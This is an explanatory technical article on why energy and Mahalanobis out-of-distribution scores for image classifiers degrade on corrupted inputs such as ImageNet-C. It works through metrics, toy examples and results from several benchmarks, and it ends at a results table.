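# Why energy and Mahalanobis out-of-distribution scores fail on corrupted inputs

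## What do energy and Mahalanobis scores measure, and what is a corruption shift?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. An ordinary image classifier has no "none of these" option. It assigns every picture class probabilities that add up to one, so some class always ranks first, often by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on handwritten digits on random noise and found an average confidence of 91%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the example of a crab picture that a classifier may confidently label "clapping".

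An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a classifier, computes a score for each input, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A flagged image might go to a person, or the system might switch to a safe state. Energy and Mahalanobis distance are two of the best-known scores. Both perform respectably on many clean test sets, but they can do much worse on images with noise, blur, bad weather or heavy compression. In some tests, the Mahalanobis distance even rates familiar objects as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. The measured severity of the failure depends heavily on what a study corrupts and what it counts as success.

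### Two kinds of shift

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large shared benchmark, defines a detector as a rule that labels an input x out-of-distribution (OOD) if S(x) ≥ λ and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. The score S is higher for more unusual inputs, and λ is a threshold that someone must choose.

An ID input is one whose true class is among those the classifier learned. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes that include airplane, bird and truck, a photo of an apple is OOD. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how the pictures look but not which classes they belong to. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, fog changes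 how a truck looks, but the correct label is still "truck". Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a blurry dog, which they count as ID.

That convention is common but not universal. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that the field never agreed on how to treat covariate shift. Earlier benchmarks either left out covariate-shifted images or treated them as OOD, which in their view contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalizing beyond the training data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should catch both kinds of shift, since style changes and corruptions can also cause unpredictable results.

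Formal definitions do not settle whether corrupted inputs are OOD. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD when practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Images of cars meet this definition for a dataset of animals. Read literally, the definition also covers images of dogs under heavy noise if the training set holds only clean photographs. The noisy dogs still count as ID because of their label, but a score is computed without the input's label.

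Both scores are post-hoc, meaning they are computed from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. The alternative is to train the network differently, for instance by showing it sample outliers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, point out that this takes extra data or a changed training objective, and can reduce accuracy on the known classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, add that post-hoc scores are popular partly because the best models come from pretraining on very large datasets, some of them not public, and changing that training is usually not feasible.

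### The standard corruptions

A corruption shift is a covariate shift caused by image degradation. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes. This gives 75 corruptions in total. They also released smaller corrupted datasets, including CIFAR-10-C.

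| Group | Corruption types, and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors, a colored salt-and-pepper pattern) |
| Blur | Defocus (lens out of focus); frosted glass (a view through such a pane); motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera rushing toward the object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on the lens); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
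| Digital | Contrast; elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing of small regions); pixelation (enlargement of a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

The corruption varies from image to image where possible, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has slight compression artifacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the set only for testing, not for training.

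The assumption that a corruption leaves the correct label unchanged is less reliable at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. In its measurements on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Yet severity 5 is common in OOD experiments, and Lee and colleagues (2026) use it for all 15 corruption types. Some of the "known" objects in such a test may be unrecognizable to anyone, so it is hard to call it a mistake when a detector flags them.

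### The energy score

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and f_c(x) denotes the logit of class c for input x. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests an OOD input.

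Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total itself:

E(x) = −log Σ exp f_c(x),

where the sum runs over all classes. (Their general formula also has a temperature parameter, and setting it to 1 gives this one.) Higher energy means more OOD.

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (6, 1, 0). The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, their sum is 407.1, and the energy is about −6.01. For the logits (2, 1.5, 1), the exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, their sum is 14.6, and the energy is about −2.68. The second input has the higher energy, so it looks more OOD. When one class is far ahead, as in the first case, the energy is very nearly minus the largest logit.

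MSP gives the same ordering here, with 99% for the first input and 51% for the second. The two scores behave differently when all the logits shift by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from each logit of the first input gives (3, −2, −3). The MSP stays at 99%, because the common factor cancels in the division, but the energy rises to −3.01. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. For ID inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them loses part of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number photo from another dataset, SVHN, had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP accepted 51% of the OOD images on average and energy accepted 33%.

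The energy score comes from energy-based models, in which the probability density of an input x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so high-energy inputs are rare. Ordinary classifiers are not trained as density models, but Liu and colleagues argue that the usual training has a similar effect. For an image of true class y, the loss is −f_y(x) + log Σ exp f_c(x). Reducing it raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others, and they conclude that this lowers the energy of the training data overall.

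That argument has a gap. Adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes the two terms of the loss by equal and opposite amounts, so the loss stays the same while the energy changes. ID images tend to have lower energy, but this is an empirical regularity of trained networks. The experiments support it for clean images, and the derivation does not extend it to foggy ones.

### The Mahalanobis score

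The Mahalanobis score works one step earlier in the network, on the features, which are the activations in the layer just before the logits. Write z for the feature vector of an input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score, and its core takes four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class c. The result is the class mean μ_c.
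2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, pool what is left over all classes, and compute one covariance matrix Σ. This matrix (no longer a summation sign) records how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction.
3. For a new input, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class.
4. Keep the smallest of these values.

This is technically a squared distance, but squaring does not change the order of the inputs. Lee and colleagues (2018) negate it, so a high score indicates a familiar input. Without the minus sign, a high score indicates an OOD input, as with energy.

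The Mahalanobis score differs from ordinary distance because the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. Suppose there are two features and two classes, with means at (0, 0) and (6, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The point (2, 0) gets 2²/4 = 1 for the first class and 4²/4 = 4 for the second, so its score is the smaller value, 1. The point (0, 2) gets 2²/0.25 = 16 for the first class and 9 + 16 = 25 for the second, so its score is 16, even though both points lie two units from the nearest mean.

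Lee and colleagues (2018) assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all these clouds have the same shape. It is known that if features were distributed like that, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. Hence, they suggest, the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. The known result doesn't prove this, because class probabilities can take the softmax form even when the features aren't Gaussian. Some evidence comes from their finding that, on three datasets, assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance classified about as accurately as the softmax layer did.

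Later tests contradicted the assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard normality test on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Müller and Hein examined several strong ImageNet models and found heavier tails than a Gaussian has and class covariances that differ markedly. The mismatch was worst in models where the Mahalanobis score is poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before the first step.

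The original method also changed each input slightly to raise its confidence score, and it combined distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the OOD set, about 45% of the OOD images passed the 95% threshold with the plain last-layer distance, compared with under 4% with the full method. Müller and Hein report that researchers have since moved to using only last-layer features, so "Mahalanobis" in a recent paper usually means the weaker, plain version. Lee and colleagues (2026) test a single-layer and a multi-layer form separately.

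### What each score keeps from the training set

After training, a Mahalanobis detector has to hold on to the class means and the covariance matrix. Two other well-known scores need something similar:

- The nearest-neighbor (KNN) score of Sun and colleagues stores the training features themselves, scaled to length one, and measures how far the new input's scaled features lie from the k-th closest of them.
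- ViM, from Wang and colleagues, stores the main directions in which training features vary. It takes the part of z that falls outside those directions, multiplies its length by a constant fitted on training data, and adds the energy score.

All three compare a new input with an explicit record of the training images' features. If those images were clean, the record describes only the features of clean images.

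Energy and MSP can be computed without the training set or any statistics computed from its features for the detector. They depend on the training data only through the frozen network's weights and normalization constants. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale features using means and variances stored during training, and corruption can make those stored values a poor fit.

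Lee and colleagues (2026) group the methods they compare by whether they need stored training statistics. Counting variants separately, eight do not and eleven do. ReAct is an energy score with one change, a cap on unusually large activations. It still belongs to the second group because the cap comes from training features.

### How to read the numbers

Suppose three ID images score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images score 3, 5 and 6.

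The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The six images make nine ID–OOD pairs, and the OOD image scores higher in all of them except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

An AUROC below 50% means that the ranking is backwards. If we swap the two sets of scores, so that the ID images have 3, 5 and 6 and the OOD images have 1, 2 and 4, the AUROC drops to 1/9, or 11%. Such a score still carries information, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 89%. But someone using the detector wouldn't know to reverse it, so it would reject familiar objects and accept new ones. When the AUROC is close to 50%, reversing the score would do little or nothing, because the score gives little or no overall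 ranking.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold λ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three ID images, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold sits just above 4. The detector then also accepts one of the three OOD images, the one that scored 3, so FPR95 is 33%. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all use this definition. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

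The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at the threshold it actually uses. On clean data, with the 95% threshold, it is about 5% by construction. If a corruption adds 3.5 to every score, the ID images score 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the OOD images score 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5. The order of the six scores stays the same, so neither of the two usual metrics changes. The AUROC is still 89%, and FPR95, with its threshold reset on the corrupted images, is still 33%. But a detector that keeps its old cutoff just above 4 flags all three ID images, so its false-alarm rate is 100%.

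### Three ways to test on corrupted images

The same imaginary corruption produces very different AUROCs depending on which images receive it. (Real corruptions do not add a fixed amount to every score, so the toy figures only illustrate the set-ups.)

If only the ID images are corrupted, they score 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, while the clean OOD images score 3, 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 3/9, or 33%. The AUROC is 100% if only the OOD images are corrupted. Yang and colleagues designed their "full-spectrum" benchmarks around shifted ID images that a detector should accept, including CIFAR-10-C, although one of these benchmarks also has a corrupted dataset on the OOD side. Zhang and colleagues mix clean and shifted images on the ID side and leave the OOD side unchanged. Mixing weakens the effect, so the AUROC in the toy example would be 61%.

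When both ID and OOD images are corrupted, the AUROC stays at 89%. Lee and colleagues (2026) apply each corruption to both sets because a change in the weather affects everything a camera records. Snow, for example, covers unfamiliar types of vehicle as much as familiar ones.

In this test, the detector should flag corrupted ID images and accept clean ones. If the corrupted images score 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5 and the clean images score 1, 2 and 4, the AUROC is 100%. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, run two versions of the test with defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at severity 5. In one, the detector should catch every corrupted image, whether or not the classifier gets it right. In the other, it has to separate corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from clean images that it gets right. Mondal and colleagues also evaluate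 detection of covariate shifts, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists ImageNet-C among its OOD datasets. All of these studies count damaged pictures of known classes as OOD, so a score that rises with noise does better in them but worse in a full-spectrum test, where those pictures should be accepted. Guille-Escuret and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that when an image is badly degraded, raising a warning may be easier than classifying it correctly.

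## What happens when only the known classes, or only the new ones, are corrupted?

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) left the ID images clean and corrupted the OOD images in 22 different ways. The corruption often did not make the OOD images easier to flag. The researchers had expected it to, because both the class and the appearance of a corrupted OOD image differ from the training data.

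### Corrupting only the new classes

The classifier was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues took 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, resized them to match CIFAR-10, and measured FPR95. They ran the corruption test on the Mahalanobis score, which they calibrated with the help of some OOD data, and on ODIN. ODIN is a variant of MSP that flattens the class probabilities and slightly changes each input to raise the classifier's confidence before taking the largest probability.

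With clean images, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 10.8% of the photos from VOC12 (a set of everyday photographs), 7.3% of those from ImageNet and 8.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Blur and geometric changes raised its error about fivefold on VOC12 and ImageNet, which would mean roughly 54% and 37%. The same corruptions lowered the error modestly on MNIST. They also lowered it on a set of photos collected from the internet, where the detector had accepted 76.5% of the clean images. Noise tended to reduce errors. ODIN's error rates also rose or fell depending on the corruption and the dataset.

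So blurring a photo of a new class can make it score more like a CIFAR-10 photo. Resizing may be the reason. Zhang and colleagues left two older OOD datasets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because resizing had created artifacts that made detection trivial. If the Mahalanobis score depended partly on such fine detail, blur would erase it even though the photo still showed a new class. This is a guess, though, and it doesn't explain why blur had the opposite effect on MNIST.

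These results are from 2020 and used one network and very small images, so the fivefold figure may not hold for current models. The change of direction is harder to dismiss, because the idea that corruption simply adds "strangeness" to an image doesn't by itself explain why some corrupted images of new classes scored as more familiar.

### Counting corrupted known classes as known

For many uses, the more pressing worry is the reverse case, where the detector flags a familiar object photographed in fog as OOD. Yang and colleagues (2022) designed their full-spectrum benchmarks to test for this. They divide test images into four groups: ordinary ID images, covariate-shifted ID images, near-OOD images that resemble the ID data, and far-OOD images that look very different from it. The detector should accept the first two groups and reject the others.

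There are three benchmarks, and the table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD images with the shifted ID images included.

| Benchmark and training data | Shifted ID images | Near-OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS: MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) and postal digits (USPS) | notMNIST (letters), FashionMNIST (clothes) | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% |
| OBJECTS: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, and ImageNet photos of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% |
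| COVID: chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | CT scans, bone X-rays | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% |

In the DIGITS benchmark, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis all reached at least 88% on notMNIST without the shifted digits. When the shifted digits, which were house numbers and postal digits, were added to the in-distribution data, MSP fell to 33% and energy to 25%, while Mahalanobis still reached 79%. At 25%, letters usually got more digit-like energy scores than digits did. But this shift is more a change of style and source than a corruption, since a color photo of a house number looks very different from a white-on-black MNIST digit.

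OBJECTS is the only one of the three with standard corruptions on the ID side. For a rough baseline, Zhang and colleagues tested the same type of network in OpenOOD v1.5 on the same two near-OOD datasets, with clean CIFAR-10 images. MSP scored 88.0%, energy 87.6% and Mahalanobis 84.2%. The full-spectrum results are lower by about 16, 22 and 12 points, respectively. These gaps are approximate because the two papers trained their networks separately.

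Mahalanobis outperforms energy on all three benchmarks, whereas later ImageNet studies found the reverse. But Mahalanobis had an advantage here. Its implementation needs validation data to set its parameters, and Yang and colleagues (2022) used held-out near-OOD images, such as 1,000 CIFAR-100 images for OBJECTS, so the detector was tuned on a sample of the "unknown" classes.

### The same test on ImageNet

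OpenOOD v1.5 brought the full-spectrum test to ImageNet in 2023. Zhang and colleagues kept the OOD images of their standard benchmark and added three kinds of shifted images to the ID side. They randomly sampled 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, covering all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They also added ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected ordinary photos. They classed OOD datasets as "near" or "far" by how hard they were to detect, because it is difficult to say which new classes are close to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes.

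With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most methods lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. Energy began at 75.9% and Mahalanobis at only 55.4%, so a 10-point drop would take Mahalanobis below chance. Zhang and colleagues plot the full-spectrum results for most scores instead of listing them. MOS had the smallest loss, from 72.9% to 66.2%, but it is not post-hoc because it trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes.

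These averages understate how far AUROC falls on the shifted images. AUROC is an average over ID–OOD pairs, so the figure for a mixture of ID images is a weighted average of the figures for its parts. The ID side has 45,000 clean images and about 50,000 shifted ones. MSP's two near-OOD results therefore imply an AUROC of about 47% for the shifted images alone, slightly worse than guessing. On far-OOD images it is about 61%. But only a fifth of the shifted images come from ImageNet-C, and these figures don't separate the effect of corruption from that of the drawings and toys.

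In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2025) later ran full-spectrum tests on a modified energy score that rescales each image's activations or logits before computing the energy. Regmi reports that it consistently beat rival methods. Losses measured on one ResNet-50 may also not carry over to other networks. Zhang and colleagues found that, on clean images, ReAct, one of the two best post-hoc scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

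### ImageNet-OOD

An OOD dataset usually differs from ImageNet in more than its classes. Its photos come from different websites and cameras and were selected differently, and a detector may respond to any of these differences. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to build a dataset in which only the classes are new.

They drew all the images from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come, so that the known and new classes were collected in the same way. To make sure the "new" classes really were new, they removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category, because a picture labeled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a known class. They dropped all living things, since ImageNet's hierarchy mixes biological groups with everyday ones and doesn't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores. They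 also excluded classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of something it knows. If the only known classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the network may have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and then a cat is arguably not new. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing images, to remove pairs that people can't tell apart in a photo, such as violins and violas. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

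They then ran nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from families such as ResNet, DenseNet and RegNet. The OOD images always came from the clean ImageNet-OOD set, while the ID images came from either clean ImageNet or one of three shifted versions. The table shows six of the scores, averaged over the networks. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of the known classes.

| AUROC against ImageNet-OOD | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
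|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Here all the ID images are corrupted, so there are no clean ones to soften the result. Energy does barely better than chance. Mahalanobis falls below 50%, so more often than not it rates a corrupted image of a known class as stranger than a clean image of a new one. MSP, the oldest and simplest of the scores, holds up best in all three shifted columns.

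Part of the drop probably comes from the detectors rejecting images too damaged to recognize, which is reasonable. But they also reject many corrupted images that the classifier gets right. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, which show new objects, and then measured the share of correctly classified images it discarded. For energy, that share rose from 19.3% on clean ImageNet to 67.4% on ImageNet-C. It rose from 59.0% to 91.7% for Mahalanobis and from 18.0% to 53.6% for MSP.

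A comparison at equal distance makes it less plausible that the shifted images are flagged more readily just because they are further from ImageNet than the new classes are. The researchers measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet neighbor, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They sorted ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-OOD (new classes) into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. At equal distance, energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. For energy, the 95% intervals for the height of the line were 0.85 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for MSP overlapped. This comparison used renditions, not corruptions, and its distances depend on the second network's features.

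### The zoomed ostrich and the untrained network

A small change to a photo can make it score as much less familiar. A ResNet-50 recognized an ostrich in one photo with close to 100% confidence, and the photo scored as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD by energy, ViM and ReAct. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognized it with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the photo now scored as more familiar than only 83.7% of them by energy, and only about 61% by ViM and ReAct. This is one picture chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

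Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran seven scores on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. They argue that a sound detector should have an AUROC of 50% on any dataset in this setting, because the networks have learned no classes. AUROCs stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD but not on the most severe corruptions, where blurred images got OOD-like scores (AUROCs above 50%) and noisy images got ID-like scores (below 50%). The results were similar on two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them.

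The argument is weaker for some scores than for others. ViM's stored statistics describe clean ImageNet photos even when the weights are random, so it isn't obviously a mistake for ViM to score blurred photos as different. Energy and MSP store no such statistics, so it is harder to see what could affect their scores other than how image statistics pass through random filters.

The directions are also the opposite of those in the 2020 study, where blur made photos of new classes easier to mistake for known ones and noise tended to make them easier to detect. The set-ups differ in many ways, including image size, and the 2020 network was trained. The untrained networks show that sensitivity to image quality doesn't require any learning, but their results can't be used to predict which way a given corruption will push a trained network's scores.

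### Novelty and image quality in one number

When a detector has to separate foggy trucks from clear pictures of new objects, the two groups differ in both class and image quality. The score is a single number that may depend on both differences, and the AUROC measures only their combined effect.

A simple model makes the problem concrete. Suppose that a new class raises the score by an amount *a*, that corruption raises it by *b*, and that scores otherwise vary from image to image along a bell curve of fixed width. The average gap between OOD and ID images is then:

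- *a* if all the images are clean
- *a* − *b* if only the ID images are corrupted
- *a* + *b* if only the OOD images are corrupted

Under these assumptions, AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2)), where σ is the width of the bell curve and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Energy's AUROC of 79.9% on clean ImageNet corresponds to a gap of 0.84, in units of σ√2, and its 51.5% on ImageNet-C to a gap of 0.04. The difference, 0.80, is the effect of corruption, which is about 95% as large as the effect of a new class (0.84). For MSP the ratio is about 83%. For Mahalanobis the gaps are 0.38 and −0.16, so corruption has about 1.4 times the effect of a new class.

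This model helps explain why Mahalanobis ends up with a reversed ranking in the table, even though it loses only 21 points and energy loses 28. In the model, corruption shifts the Mahalanobis score less than the energy score, relative to each score's ordinary variation. But Mahalanobis was much worse at detecting new classes to begin with, so a smaller shift was enough to reverse its ranking. Which score suffers most therefore depends on whether one compares the points lost or the final results.

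In the model, the result also depends heavily on which side is corrupted. With the same *a* and *b*, corrupting only the OOD images would raise energy from 80% to about 95%, and Mahalanobis from 65% to about 82%. A paper reporting this result could call the detector robust, though the detector and the corruption would be the same.

In real scores, *b* can be negative for some images, as the blur results from 2020 suggest. Corruption may also shrink *a* by destroying the details that make a new class recognizable as new, and a test that corrupts only one side can't distinguish a smaller *a* from a larger *b*. Corrupting both sides alike would cancel *b* if it were constant, so any remaining loss would have another cause.

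An ImageNet comparison in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark mainly for medical images, measures the two effects separately. The Mahalanobis score told corrupted ImageNet photos from clean ones with an AUROC of 70.8%, but told near-OOD classes from clean ImageNet with only 55.4%. ViM had 83.8% and 72.1%, and KNN 83.9% and 71.1%. All three scores picked up damage more readily than they picked up a new but similar class. (For far-OOD classes the order was the other way round, at 74.3%, 92.7% and 90.2%.)

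### The confound in clean benchmarks

Image quality can interfere with OOD detection even when no noise has been added. Yang and colleagues (2022) built a detector using only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect contrast, texture and other aspects of style. With clean MNIST as the ID data, this detector reached an AUROC of 99.8% on notMNIST and averaged nearly 100% on the far-OOD sets. It beat all the established scores they tried, despite using almost no information about digits. When they added the shifted digits, its AUROC on near-OOD images dropped to 70.3%.

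The proposed remedy, SEM, estimates how unusual an image's final features are and subtracts how unusual its first-layer statistics are, in the hope that style cancels out. This assumes that style and content are independent. The full version also fine-tunes the network. On the near-OOD images of DIGITS, SEM raised the AUROC from 69.8% with Mahalanobis to 88.5%. On OBJECTS, the benchmark with real corruptions, the AUROC rose only from 72.5% to 75.7%.

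Some of the apparent advantage of newer scores over MSP may also have come from differences in the kind of picture. On OpenImage-O, an OOD dataset from a different photo source, energy beat MSP by 3.0 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, energy's lead was 0.1 points and ViM had none. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, which are more common in OpenImage-O.

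All 13 networks in that study are convolutional, and none is newer than 2023. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models and matched the known-class and OOD images more closely. They point out that ImageNet-OOD takes its images from outside the standard ImageNet set and so may retain some covariate shift. They took their own OOD images from the ImageNet validation set, starting with 2,597 that a recent relabeling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes and keeping the 655 that annotators could confidently identify as something else.

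They tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight networks, up to DINOv3-7B, a very large model trained on unlabeled images. At the 95% threshold, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images, and the best score on a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Matching the source is only one reason for these poor results. People had once mislabeled these images as ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the old label, such as a different breed.

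The ranking of the scores has changed, however. Mahalanobis++ or a close variant of it was the best score on six of the eight networks, whereas the plain Mahalanobis score trailed energy by 15 points on the older convolutional networks. The weak clean baseline that made the 2023 reversal easy may therefore be partly due to the models and the missing length normalization. Rozumnyi and colleagues compare the scores on clean images only, so their results don't show whether Mahalanobis++ on a model like DINOv3 would still rank a foggy truck as more unusual than an object from a new class.

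## What happens when known and new classes are corrupted alike?

Corrupting the ID and OOD images alike cancels out any rise in score that all corrupted images share, but detection still gets much worse. On two ImageNet networks, the Mahalanobis score ranked a new-class image as more unusual than a known-class one in 81% and 89% of pairs when both images were clean, but in only 26% and 22% when both were equally corrupted. Energy stayed above the 50% expected by chance on both networks, but only slightly on one.

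### Why both sides change together

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, describe a self-driving car whose surroundings change from day to night and from clear to foggy. In their version of the problem, the known and unknown inputs both drift gradually, and the detector must adapt.

Lee and colleagues (2026) add that the environment limits which unknown objects can appear. A car may encounter a type of vehicle that its classifier never learned, but it won't receive a medical scan or a satellite picture.

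Researchers in open-set test-time adaptation already test this way. They update a classifier on unlabeled images as they arrive, some of which show unknown classes. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses the energy score on corrupted OOD images, and *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) applies the same corruption types to the OOD images as to the ID images. These papers are mainly about the updated classifier, but work of this kind often includes the original, frozen classifier as a baseline, and those baselines provide a partial check on the results below.

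### The benchmark

Lee and colleagues applied each of the 15 standard corruptions, at severity 5, to both the ID and OOD images. With ImageNet as the ID data, they used five OOD sets: Places and SUN (scenes), iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures (surface patterns) and ImageNet-O (pictures outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes). With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they used SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures.

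For each setting, they drew 100 batches of 100 ID and 100 OOD images each and averaged the per-batch AUROCs. Batching matters for their own detector, DART, which learns from the stream of test images, but it matters little for energy or Mahalanobis, which score each image separately. The even split shouldn't matter for these two scores either. When Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested streams with 25%, 50% and 75% OOD images in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, a frozen ResNet-50 had the same AUROC each time.

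Lee and colleagues used RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network, for their main ImageNet test and repeated the test on a ResNet-50 in an appendix. For CIFAR-100, they used a WideResNet trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image to make the classifier more robust to corruption.

Besides the scores introduced earlier, the comparison includes these:

- Relative Mahalanobis compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole.
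- Multi-layer Mahalanobis uses layer weights that Lee and colleagues fitted with slightly altered images standing in for OOD data.
- GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that a loss produces in the network.
- NNGuide combines similarity to stored training features with the classifier's confidence.

### Two ImageNet networks

The table gives the average AUROC over the five OOD sets. The corrupted columns also average over the 15 corruptions.

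| Score | RegNetY, clean | RegNetY, corrupted | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% | 84.4% | 61.7% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 89.6% | 60.8% |
| GradNorm | 57.3% | 77.4% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| KNN | 75.9% | 37.8% | 88.1% | 58.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% | 87.6% | 21.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 80.6% | 26.3% | 89.0% | 22.2% |
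| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 86.9% | 36.4% | 70.1% | 48.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% | 85.0% | 46.6% |
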